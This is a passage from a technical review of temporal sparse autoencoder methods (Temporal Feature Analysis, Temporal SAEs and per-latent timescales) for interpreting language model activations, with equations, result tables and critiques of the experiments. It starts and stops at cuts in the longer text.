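$$d(t)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top x')^2\big]}.$$

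The estimate equals $k$ if the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. In both Gemma and Llama, it rose steadily with position. On web text, the plotted values lie between about 90 and 120 for Gemma and between about 300 and 500 for Llama. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each text, the estimate stayed nearly constant across positions.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each activation and those a fixed number of tokens earlier. The similarity would be the same throughout a stationary sequence, but it changed with position.

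Finally, they projected each activation onto the span of the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, the projection accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

The results contradict both parts of the prior, but two of them are weaker than they look. The rise in dimension is good evidence that the distribution of activations changes with position, but poor evidence that later tokens need more latents, because the estimate compares different texts and does not count the features in any one activation. If every activation contained exactly one feature, and the texts contained 50 different features at position 20 and 100 at position 500, the estimate would double from 50 to 100, but one active latent would still be enough for every token. The estimate's absolute values are also unreliable, since other plots in the conference version of *Priors in Time* show the same statistic for Gemma,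 on the same dataset, between about 6 and 10.

The 80% figure needs a suitable baseline. 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations and about 12% in Llama's 4,096-dimensional ones. The plots include such a random baseline, but activations from any text tend to vary along the same few directions, so 500 activations from an unrelated text would probably account for much more. The difference between this unrelated-text baseline and 80% would show how much comes from the particular context. The projection also uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so it measures how much the current activation overlaps with them, not how well they predict it.

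A plain SAE that reconstructs correlated activations accurately must preserve the correlations in some form, so the correlations alone do not prove that plain SAEs lose information about context. The later experiments examine whether the SAE's codes make these correlations easy to find.

### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

The method borrows an assumption from computational neuroscience, that a signal combines slowly changing content, which recent history accounts for, with fast changes that bring new information. It writes each activation as a predictable part and a novel part, both built from the same dictionary $D$:

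$$x_t\approx Dz_t^{p}+Dz_t^{n}.$$

For each token, the computation has four steps:

1. An encoder with a ReLU turns the current activation and all earlier ones into preliminary codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current token's code with each earlier code and gives more weight to those that match. The weights are positive and add up to one.
3. The weighted combination of the earlier codes becomes the predictable code $z_t^p$. It has no limit on the number of active latents.
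4. The method subtracts $Dz_t^p$ from the activation and encodes the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK rule, which gives the sparse novel code $z_t^n$.

Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t-D(z_t^{p}+z_t^{n})\rVert_2^2+\lambda R(z_t^{n})\Big),$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty, which the TopK rules make unnecessary. Sparsity applies to the novel code alone, and so does the assumption of independence across positions. The full code can be correlated from token to token. Lubana and colleagues accept that the novel codes may not be independent either.

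The paper describes the predicted part and the new part as orthogonal. They would be orthogonal if the predicted part were an exact projection onto the context, but the loss has no term that requires this. In the trained Gemma version, they were nearly orthogonal, with an average similarity of −0.02.

### A worked sentence

Suppose the activations for the sentence "The dog barked" have only three coordinates, which record whether the text is about animals, whether the word is "dog", and whether it is "barked". The activation is $(0,0,0)$ for "The", $(1,1,0)$ for "dog" and $(1,0,1)$ for "barked". The decoder directions match the coordinates, and the novel code can use one latent.

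At "dog", the only earlier token contributes nothing, so both the topic and the word are new. One latent can represent only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1.

At "barked", the attention layer gives most of its weight to "dog", because both activations contain the animal topic. With weights of 0.9 on "dog" and 0.1 on "The", the predictable code is $(0.9,0.9,0)$ and the remainder is $(0.1,-0.9,1)$. The single novel latent represents "barked", but the code still wrongly includes "dog" at 0.9, and the squared error is 0.82. Training can lower this error by changing the attention layer so that it passes on the topic but not "dog". The predictable code is then $(0.9,0,0)$, the remainder is $(0.1,0,1)$, and the error falls to 0.01. A plain SAE with one active latent could represent only the topic or "barked", with an error of 1.

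The saving comes from representing the topic without using any of the sparse code's limited latents. "Predictable" has an unusual meaning in this example, because the attention layer used the activation at "barked" itself to select relevant earlier tokens, rather than predicting from the earlier tokens alone.

### Reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and three kinds of plain SAE on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained all the SAEs themselves because results from public SAEs varied widely by source. The table gives the normalised reconstruction error, then the share of variance explained. "Prediction only" is a version trained without the novel code.

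| Text | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Temporal Feature Analysis | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.20 / 60% | 0.155 / 71% | 0.152 / 72% | 0.139 / 73% | 0.34 / 29% |
| Web text | 0.19 / 69% | 0.144 / 78% | 0.139 / 79% | 0.139 / 79% | 0.36 / 40% |
| Code | 0.20 / 65% | 0.154 / 75% | 0.149 / 75% | 0.152 / 75% | 0.38 / 33% |

Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs activations about as well as BatchTopK, even though it has an additional code with no sparsity limit. The case for the method therefore depends on whether its two parts are easier to understand than an ordinary code.

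The predictable part makes up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64–66% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues note that the predictable part's share of length is close to the 80% from their projection test, but that test measured variance, so the comparable figure is 11–17%.

A simpler explanation is that the predictable part mostly reproduces a component shared by all tokens. Suppose each activation is a fixed vector of length 3 plus a perpendicular vector of length 1 that varies from token to token. Copying the fixed vector from earlier tokens would account for 90% of the squared length but none of the variance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predictable code also follows events within a story even after subtracting the code's average.

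### Stories and events

On short children's stories from the TinyStories dataset, the researchers reduced each token's code to three dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. They then measured the tortuosity of the path from the first token to the last, which is higher when the path has more turns. In one story, tortuosity was 2.8 for the predictable codes, 98.2 for the novel codes, 108.6 for the ReLU SAE and 86.9 for the TopK SAE. Hierarchical clustering of the predictable codes grouped tokens by event, while clustering of the SAE codes tended to group repetitions of the same word, such as "and", from across the story.

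The original activations scored 76.9, much closer to the SAEs than to the predictable codes, so the path was already not smooth in Gemma before the SAEs encoded it. The predictable codes are smoother than the activations, but averaging over earlier tokens could cause this by itself, since one more token changes a long average very little. *Priors in Time* does not include the natural control, a moving average of plain SAE codes. The version trained on prediction alone had paths with more turns and clusters that matched events less clearly, which shows that attention isn't sufficient for the full effect.

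Another test used a Fourier transform along the token positions to split each story's activations into slow and fast components, each with about half of the energy. The researchers compared the codes with each component using CKA, a score that is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. The predictable codes scored 0.75 against the slow component and 0.18 against the fast one, while the novel codes scored 0.19 and 0.75, so the division does separate the two timescales. The three SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow component and 0.54 for the fast one, so their codes mix the two, with somewhat more fast content. Some individual SAE latents might still follow only slow content, which a score for the whole code cannot detect.

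To measure events directly, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes and label the events. In one, two girls look at the stars and then start writing Python. After subtracting the average code, they compared the cosine similarity of tokens from the same event with that of tokens from different events. TopK codes scored 0.13 within events and 0.02 across them, BatchTopK 0.12 and 0.01, and ReLU about 0.3 and 0.2. For the predictable codes, similarity was about 0.56 within events and close to zero across them. (The column labels in the conference version seem to give the 0.56 to the novel codes, but the discussion and the similarity maps attribute the high value to the predictable ones.)

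The difference is large, but the comparison favours dense codes. Two sparse codes share few active latents even when their tokens have related meanings, so their cosine similarity is usually low. Tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, and nearby tokens share much of their context. Comparing pairs at equal distances, or training a classifier to find the boundaries from each kind of code, would be fairer.

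Temporal Feature Analysis also tolerated noise better. As Gaussian noise in the activations increased, the variance explained by the SAEs fell to almost zero, while Temporal Feature Analysis's declined more slowly. Averaging probably helps here too, because if the noise is independent, an equal average over 25 tokens contains a fifth as much noise as a single token. The story results looked similar on Llama 3.1 8B, but the SAEs in that comparison had not finished training.

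### Ambiguous sentences

In "The old man the boat", readers first take "the old man" as a phrase and then have to reinterpret "man" as a verb. Language models can often parse these garden path sentences correctly. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the codes for this sentence, the predictable codes connected "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while the SAE codes matched the misleading reading.

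For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 garden path sentences and an unambiguous version of each (for example, "The sailors man the boat"). The researchers compared the average codes of the subject, verb and object phrases. In a good code, they expected the verb to be more similar to the object than to the subject. They also expected the similarity between verb and subject to be about the same in both sets, because the model cannot resolve the ambiguity before it reaches the object. The table gives the average cosine similarity for the two sets of sentences, with the lower value first.

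| Code | Verb and subject | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.26, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.96 |
| TopK SAE | 0.09, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.78 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.05, 0.44 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| Novel part | −0.06, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.52 |
| Predictable part | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.79, 0.85 |

Every code has the first property, including the plain SAEs' codes, so it isn't evidence for the temporal method. Only the predictable part has the second property, stability, but this is weak evidence of correct parsing because a code that contained only the topic of the sentence would also be stable. The two versions also differ in their wording or punctuation, and a code that represents individual words should change when "old" becomes "sailors". A more convincing test would use the same words in both sets and check whether a researcher can identify from the code which reading the model has adopted.

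### A grid learned from context

Lubana and colleagues report one experiment that intervenes on the model, whereas the experiments so far only compare codes. It is based on a task that Park and colleagues devised in 2025. They assigned an ordinary word such as "apple" or "car" to each of nine points on a three-by-three grid, and took a random walk of 500 steps between neighbouring points. Gemma received only the resulting list of words. After enough steps, its predictions followed the grid, and its activations formed a recognisable grid when projected onto two principal components.

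The predictable codes reproduced the grid clearly, while the novel codes and the SAEs reproduced it only partly. This geometry could again come from averaging. A random walk moves between neighbouring points, so an average of recent word codes is similar for words that are close on the grid, even if the model has learned nothing about the grid. Running the method on fixed word vectors, without a language model, would show how much of the grid arises this way.

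In the intervention, the researchers moved the last token's representation to another word's position on the grid and checked whether the model then predicted that word's neighbours. Changing the predictable code had the expected effect for four of the nine words, while changing the SAE codes had essentially no effect. The main text states that no other code allowed such edits, but the appendix reports that changing the novel code also worked for two of those four words. The test therefore supports a causal role for some of the information in the predictable code, but it doesn't show that only the predictable code contains that information.

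### What the predictable part contains

Researchers can analyze the novel part with the same tools they use for a plain SAE. For each novel latent, Lubana and colleagues collected the text that most activated it and the words that the latent made more or less likely. They found latents for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, which looked much like those of the Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper gives examples but no scores, so the comparison does not establish that the novel latents are in general as interpretable as Gemma Scope's.

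The predictable part is harder to interpret. About 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 dictionary entries are used mainly for it, and most of these are active at the same time, so a researcher cannot inspect them one by one at a given token as with a sparse code. The main experiments all examine the geometry of the whole code, and none assigns a meaning to a single predictable latent.

Within one text, the predictable codes vary along relatively few directions. Their effective rank is 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel codes. Restricting the attention layer to low-rank matrices gave similar reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest treating low rank as an alternative kind of sparsity, in which many latents are active but move together.

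Low rank makes the predictable part easier to interpret, but two difficulties remain. Rotating the 20 to 30 directions gives an equally good description, so there is no obvious set of axes to interpret, and the same is true of the latents inside a group. The directions can also differ from one text to the next. If a story's topic, setting and current event all belong to the predictable part, we still need a way to separate them. One could train a plain or group-sparse autoencoder on this part alone. Until someone does, Temporal Feature Analysis locates slowly changing information but leaves most of its contents unexplained.

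The researchers applied the autoencoders, trained only on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, to the chat version, using the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations. In a two-dimensional UMAP plot, only the predictable codes cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and they changed gradually from early to late tokens. In the example conversation, the predictable codes had a tortuosity of 2.0, compared with 24.8 for the original activations and 26.5 to 32.2 for the other codes. Speaker role is useful to recover, but it stays the same for long stretches, so it is the kind of property that averaging over context preserves best.

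### Whether the model uses the division

A language model could plausibly represent what the context predicts separately from what is new, since attention adds context to an activation that began as a representation of the current word alone. But the same activation can be divided in many ways, so reconstructing it well from two parts doesn't show that the model represents those parts separately.

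The training runs suggest that the loss alone does not determine how the signal is divided between the predictable and novel parts. Early on, the novel part reconstructs most of the signal, because copying the current activation is easier than building it from earlier ones. After an unstable phase, the predictable part takes over. The total loss falls smoothly throughout, so very different divisions can fit about equally well. In some runs, the novel part suddenly took over again and left the predictable part useless. This was rare on Gemma and frequent on Llama, until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK for the novel code. They propose training the predictable part to reconstruct the activation on its own and the novel part to reconstruct only what remains, which would stop the two from competing.

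Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that systematic interventions are still missing. A suitable experiment would remove each part from the activation separately and compare the effects on the model's predictions. If the model uses this division, removing the predictable part should mainly worsen predictions that depend on distant context, such as the name of a character from an earlier paragraph. Removing the novel part should mainly worsen predictions that depend on the current word. Researchers could also compare the predictable part with what the model's attention layers add to the activation.

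The division may also apply to only part of the network. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suspect that later layers discard context that is no longer needed to choose the next word, in which case a plain SAE's assumption of independence may suit those layers better. The unstable training could also explain the result. The novel part had also accounted for most of the reconstruction at a middle layer of Llama, and changing the selection rule alone restored the predictable part there.

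## Keeping features consistent between neighbouring tokens

Temporal Feature Analysis uses an attention layer to bring earlier tokens into the code. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues used a simpler method for their Temporal SAE (T-SAE). Its encoder still processes one token at a time, but an added loss term favours similar codes for neighbouring tokens. They wanted latents for what a passage is about, whereas many latents in existing SAEs respond to small details of wording. They found more than 50 latents for the word "the" in one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

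### Slow causes behind fast signals

The method assumes that meaningful causes change more slowly than the raw signals they produce. When an animal walks past a camera, the brightness of each pixel changes quickly from frame to frame, but the animal's position changes gradually and its species stays the same. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) credits this idea to Földiák (1991) and to slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002.

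Slow feature analysis looks for functions of the input whose outputs $y_j(t)$ change as little as possible over time. In discrete steps, it minimises the average of $(y_j(t)-y_j(t-1))^2$. Each output must have mean zero and variance one, and different outputs must be uncorrelated. Without these conditions, the best output would be a constant, which carries no information. With them, the average squared change equals $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive values, so a correlation of 0.99 gives 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.

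Slow feature analysis requires neither sparsity nor groups. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen included both in their 2003 "bubbles" model of natural video, which extends topographic ICA over time. A bubble is a burst of activity in which a few neighbouring components switch on together, stay active for a while and switch off together. The approximate log-likelihood adds up squared components over nearby moments as well as nearby positions on the grid:

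$$\log\tilde L(W)=\sum_t\sum_j G\Big(\sum_\tau\sum_i \phi(\tau)\,h(i,j)\,(w_i^\top x_{t-\tau})^2\Big)+T\log\lvert\det W\rvert .$$

The weights $\phi(\tau)$ determine how far a bubble extends in time. If only the current moment has nonzero weight, the model reduces to topographic ICA.

This model rewards persistence in a neighbourhood's total squared activity, even if its individual components change. If a feature's value moves a quarter of the way around a circle between two frames, both coordinates change but the sum of their squares does not, so the bubble continues. A T-SAE compares individual latents, so it would treat the same movement as an inconsistency. A group-sparse autoencoder could avoid this by applying the temporal term to the norm of each group's latents.

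### How a Temporal SAE works

Bhalla and colleagues assume that two kinds of variable determine each token. High-level variables, such as topic and intent, stay roughly the same throughout a sequence. Low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, apply to one token. They also assume that the high-level variables alone are enough to reconstruct the activation roughly. Training has four parts:

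1. Divide the latents into a high-level set (the first 20% in the main experiments) and a low-level set (the rest).
2. Reconstruct the activation from the high-level latents alone and penalise the error.
3. Reconstruct it again from all the latents and penalise that error too. The low-level latents therefore learn what the high-level ones miss, as in a Matryoshka SAE with two levels.
4. Compare the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens using a contrastive term, which has the same weight as the reconstruction terms.

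For the last part, each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, shuffled so that they come from many texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair $i$ and that of the previous token in pair $j$. The contrastive term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

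The first logarithm rewards a current token for resembling its own predecessor more than it resembles the previous tokens in other pairs. The second makes the same comparison starting from the previous token.

### An example with two sequences

Suppose a batch has one pair of tokens from a biology text and one from a legal text, and there are two high-level latents. The biology tokens have the codes $(1,0)$ and then $(0.8,0.6)$, while both legal tokens have the code $(0,1)$. The biology tokens have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, but the second also has a similarity of 0.6 to the first legal token.

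Matching current tokens to previous ones gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{0.6-0.8})=0.60$ for biology and $\log(1+e^{0-1})=0.31$ for law. Matching previous tokens to current ones gives 0.37 and 0.51. Averaging each direction over the two pairs and adding the results gives 0.90. The table compares this total with the totals for three other possible sets of codes, and with the average squared change between neighbours.

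| High-level codes | Average squared change | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A different latent for each text | 0 | 0.63 |
| The same code for every token | 0 | 1.39 |
| No latents shared by any two tokens | 2 | 1.39 |

A smoothness penalty alone is zero for codes that stay constant within each text but differ between texts, and also for codes that are the same everywhere. If the informative codes vary at all within a text, their penalty is higher than that of a constant code. The contrastive term rules out the constant code because it also requires different texts to have different codes. The variance condition in slow feature analysis serves the same purpose.

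As a side effect, the term pushes the latents to distinguish between texts in a batch even when they share a subject. In a batch of two biology texts with the same high-level code, the loss would be 1.39, the value for a collapsed code, and the latents could lower it only by distinguishing one text from the other. This pressure is weaker in a large batch. If one in ten of the other texts shares the topic, latents that represent only the topic still achieve about 84% of the possible reduction in the loss. But identifying the particular text always lowers the loss, whether or not its distinguishing features relate to meaning.

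### Choosing a more distant token

Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same phrase, so their codes may be similar for that reason rather than because of a lasting topic. Bhalla and colleagues therefore tested a variant that compares each token with a randomly chosen one fewer than 25 tokens earlier. They also changed the share of high-level latents and, in another test, replaced the contrastive term with the squared change between neighbours.

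The table gives the difference from the standard T-SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Smoothness measures how sharply the high-level latents change, so a positive difference means they became less smooth. The last three columns show how well classifiers given five latents could identify the subject of an exam question, the particular question and a word's part of speech.

| Variant | Smoothness | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
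|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant token | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| 50% high-level latents | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level latents | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared change only | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing distant tokens made it easier to identify the question but not its subject. This fits the concern that the loss rewards recognising a particular text.

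The squared-change version did not collapse. Its high-level latents became less smooth, and it used a larger share of the dictionary. The reconstruction terms probably prevented collapse, since a constant high-level code can reproduce only the average activation. The main practical benefit of the contrastive term in a complete T-SAE therefore seems to be making the latents more informative about the text.

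### Smoothness, reconstruction and explanations

In their main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile. The SAEs had about 16,000 latents, with an average of 20 active per token. The Matryoshka SAE is the closest baseline because it had the same 20–80 split as the T-SAE.

The smoothness measure takes each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, divides it by the change in the model's activation at that point, and averages the result over the latents active in the text. Llama 3.3 70B wrote and tested the descriptions used for the explanation scores.

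| Model and method | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, T-SAE | 94% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 95% | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma, T-SAE | 75% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
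| Gemma, BatchTopK | 76% | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The T-SAE reconstructs almost as well as the baselines, but its dictionary as a whole is hardly smoother. The loss mainly sorts steady latents into the high-level set and variable ones into the low-level set. A wavelet measure that compares fast with slow variation shows this division more clearly. The T-SAE's high- and low-level latents scored 3.85 and 13.96, compared with 7.94 and 9.17 for the Matryoshka SAE.

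Explanation scores did not improve, and on Pythia they were slightly lower. The temporal term also did not reduce absorption. On the first-letter test, mean absorption was 24% for the T-SAE and 22% for the Matryoshka SAE, and the T-SAE split each letter over slightly more latents on average (2.19 against 1.96). The paper's text reports fewer split latents for the T-SAE, but its table shows more.

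### Topic, text and part of speech

To find out what the latents represent, Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the SAE codes for the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers had to identify the question's subject, such as European history (semantic information), which question the tokens came from (contextual information), and each word's part of speech (syntactic information). The T-SAE did clearly better than both baselines on the first two, with little or no loss on the third. Tests on Wikipedia and web text gave similar results.

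In separate tests of the two sets of latents, the high-level set held more information about subjects and questions, while part of speech was about equally easy to identify from either. The low-level latents therefore specialise in local information, but the high-level latents contain some too, because they must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

Some of these measures are more independent of the training loss than others. Smoothness is close to what the contrastive term optimises. Identifying the question is too, since the term makes tokens from the same text similar and tokens from different texts distinct. Identifying the subject is a better test because the loss never uses subject labels. But if tokens from the same question appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can identify the subject by recognising the question. Holding out whole questions would prevent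 this. Part of speech, explanation scores and steering are even less directly related to the loss, and of these only steering showed a clear advantage.

### Steering and preference data

To test steering, the researchers increased one latent at a time in Gemma 2 2B and had Llama 3.3 70B rate whether the output contained the intended concept and remained coherent. Across 30 concepts and a wide range of strengths, the T-SAE gave a better trade-off between the two than the researchers' Matryoshka SAE or a public one. At the highest strength shown for medical case reports, the T-SAE produced a readable description of a patient, while the Matryoshka SAE produced a string of repeated digits. The researchers suggest that T-SAE latents suit steering because they are trained to stay active over a passage, and steering keeps a latent active throughout the output.

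The choice of latents could explain part of this advantage. Bhalla and colleagues say that the first 20% of latents are high-level. If their list of steered latents follows that numbering, about three-quarters of the T-SAE latents came from the high-level set, but only about half of the Matryoshka latents came from that SAE's inner dictionary, which tends to learn more general features. The judge also scored each output against the steered latent's description, and some descriptions were much narrower than others. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the public SAE. Steering with matched latents from the inner dictionary would show how much the temporal term contributes.

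In a second case study, the researchers compared the average latents of chosen and rejected answers in 1,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Rejected answers had higher values for latents about crime and violence, as expected, but also for "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". These last two led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for chosen ones, because raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a short, irrelevant one, and they preferred the irrelevant one. With the Matryoshka SAE, the same comparison instead highlighted latents such as "specific bicycle components".

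This is the kind of unexpected pattern that SAEs are supposed to reveal, although counting tokens would also have shown the difference in length. The T-SAE's list had some less meaningful latents too. Its largest difference was for a latent described as "varied text concepts", and the top 15 included latents for the word "the" and for phone numbers.

### Tests by other researchers

Luo and colleagues trained T-SAEs on the same layers of the same two models as a baseline for their own method, which learns a timescale for each latent. On Gemma, the high-level latents were again smoother than the low-level ones, at 0.10 against 0.15. On Pythia, they were less smooth, at 0.18 against 0.11, although the original study had reported 0.09 against 0.17. The two sets also did not differ clearly in how long a latent's direction remained present in later activations. The separation into slow and fast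 latents may therefore depend on details of training, at least in the smaller model.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared T-SAEs with SAEs trained on the average activation of a longer chunk of text. They used a newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and 65,536 latents. They also divided the T-SAE's cosine similarities by 0.1, which makes the contrastive term much more sensitive to small differences.

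One test used each SAE's codes to match a passage with another from the same document. There were 749 candidates, and the matching passages had few words in common. The T-SAE ranked the right passage in the top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for an SAE that encodes single tokens. An SAE trained to predict a neighbouring chunk reached 77.0%. This task again resembles the contrastive loss, because both reward recognising text from the same source.

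The advantage was smaller for broad subjects. For scientific papers, 67.8% of a T-SAE code's nearest neighbours came from the same field, compared with 66.7% for BatchTopK. When Wang and colleagues used codes of older papers to classify newer ones, the T-SAE and BatchTopK were practically equal, at 74.4% and 74.5%.

Both studies promote competing methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune the T-SAE carefully. Still, their results and the original ablations suggest that the contrastive term improves recognition of a particular text more reliably than recognition of its subject.

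### Changes that are abrupt but real

The assumption that high-level variables stay constant is wrong for some of the properties researchers care about most. A single "not" can reverse a claim, and the speaker in a conversation can change from one token to the next. If the loss smooths over such changes, the high-level latents will make these properties look more stable than they are.

The effect should depend on how long each state lasts. If speakers alternate every 100 tokens, only 1% of neighbouring pairs cross a change, so a latent for the current speaker is consistent almost everywhere. The distant variant compares each token with one 1 to 24 positions back, so about 12.5% of pairs cross a change and such a latent is discouraged much more. Even the standard version is more likely to discourage latents for brief states. For example, a latent that marks a four-token negated phrase is inconsistent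 at two of the five neighbouring pairs that include part of the phrase.

The encoder receives only the current activation, so it cannot keep an earlier token's code after the activation changes. But it can learn to ignore the direction in which the activation changed. Low-level latents would then have to represent the change, because the second reconstruction uses all the latents. The information would probably still be in the dictionary, but a researcher who looked at only the high-level latents would miss it.

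In one test with abrupt changes of topic, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, then plotted the eight most active latents. Most changed sharply at the boundaries between texts, so the smoothing loss had not prevented latents from responding to large changes of subject. A few kept firing in later, unrelated texts. The researchers suggest that the model itself retains earlier context, but the smoothing loss could also favour latents that respond to this leftover information. Checking whether the same directions stay active across texts in a plain SAE would help separate the two explanations.

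Luo and colleagues measured this kind of separation on one sequence made of sentences from four subjects. The average similarity between tokens in the T-SAE's high-level latents was 0.14 higher within a subject than across subjects. The gap was 0.57 for the slowest latents in their own method, which accumulate information from earlier tokens. BatchTopK and Matryoshka codes showed almost no separation. The T-SAE's high-level latents reflect changes of subject better than plain SAEs do, but a single sequence is little evidence.

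A test of backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another, comes closer to testing the main risk. Wang and colleagues searched each dictionary for a latent that detected backtracking, then removed cue words such as "wait" from the passages while keeping the change of plan. The T-SAE latent detected fewer than 5% of the edited passages, while the latent from the SAE trained to reconstruct a chunk's average detected 66%. The temporal loss is unlikely to explain T-SAE's low detection rate, because the BatchTopK latent also detected fewer than 5%. The T-SAE and BatchTopK latents had probably been detecting the cue words.

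None of these tests covers negation or a change of speaker. The event-boundary and garden path tests in *Priors in Time* do not address this either, because they concern Temporal Feature Analysis. A direct test could use pairs of sentences such as "The patient has a fever" and "The patient does not have a fever". If classifiers could distinguish the sentences using the low-level latents but not the high-level ones, the loss would have put an important change of meaning in the wrong set. Running the same test on a Matryoshka SAE would show whether the temporal term was responsible.

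### Later uses

Researchers have begun to use T-SAEs to study how training changes a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. The researchers trained a T-SAE on layer 16 of a model trained on the full set of problems, then applied it unchanged to models trained only on easy, medium or hard ones. They found 5 latents that became more closely associated with reasoning words only in the easy-problem model, 4 only in the medium and 35 only in the hard.

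Training on hard problems also weakened many existing reasoning latents and strengthened some latents for superficial patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry. The researchers connect this to the erratic effect of training on hard problems, which sometimes rewards a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. They then used the reasoning latents to adjust the training signal. The resulting model averaged 38.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, while a model trained in the ordinary way on all the problems averaged 36.7%.

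The score used to select these latents depends on a list of reasoning words, and Wang and colleagues' backtracking result shows that a latent can easily activate on such words without detecting reasoning. The benchmark gain suggests that the latents carry a useful signal, but not that they represent reasoning steps.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the contrastive term from text to video, comparing nearby image patches across frames and, in some versions, within a frame. There, the term competes with reconstruction for the limited number of active latents, so increasing its weight makes the codes more consistent but less accurate.

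## Feature-specific timescales and image regions

The contrastive term in a T-SAE applies the same pressure for consistency to every high-level latent and none to the others. But features in text have more than two timescales. A document's topic can last for hundreds of tokens, a quotation for a few dozen and a punctuation mark for one. Pressure strong enough to keep the topic steady would blur the punctuation, and weakening it to avoid this would leave the topic almost unaffected. Luo and colleagues instead learned a timescale for each latent during training. They first checked whether the latents of ordinary SAEs differ in how long their features last.

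### Persistence in ordinary SAEs

Luo and colleagues used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They compared natural documents with a control made by joining sentences from different documents. Each sentence in the control is coherent, but the topic changes from one sentence to the next.

The first test measures whether the signal along a latent's decoder direction persists after the latent fires. Let $p_j(t)$ be the dot product of the activation at token $t$ with the decoder direction of latent $j$, and let $\bar p_j$ be its average over all tokens. Persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

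$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(t+\tau)\mid j\text{ fires at }t]-\bar p_j}{\mathbb{E}[p_j(t)\mid j\text{ fires at }t]-\bar p_j}.$$

If the signal averages 1 overall, 5 when the latent fires and 2 sixteen tokens later, then $R_j(16)$ is 0.25. In natural documents, the typical value was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, while in the control it reached zero much earlier. In the fitted curves, the signal after 64 tokens was about 26% of its one-token value in natural documents and 2–3% in the control. The decay rate varied widely between latents.

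This shows that something related to the latent persists, but it may not be the feature itself. Decoder directions overlap, so a mention of proteins after the "enzyme" latent fires could raise the signal along that latent's direction.

In the second test, the researchers kept the SAE fixed and added a contribution from the code $\tau$ tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per latent. On Pythia, the code from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's remaining error and 0.61% of the Matryoshka SAE's. On Gemma, it removed about 0.4% for both. Codes from shuffled documents never helped. Between 76% and 91% of the fitted weights were positive, so most latents contributed again along their own direction at the next token.

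The gains are consistent but very small. The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4% of its error recovers only about 0.1% of the total variance.

Another experiment let each past latent also contribute the directions of eight other latents. Choosing the eight with the most similar decoder directions helped more than choosing eight that tended to fire nearby. Carrying information between latents that fire together gained little, at least for reconstruction.

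### A coefficient for each latent

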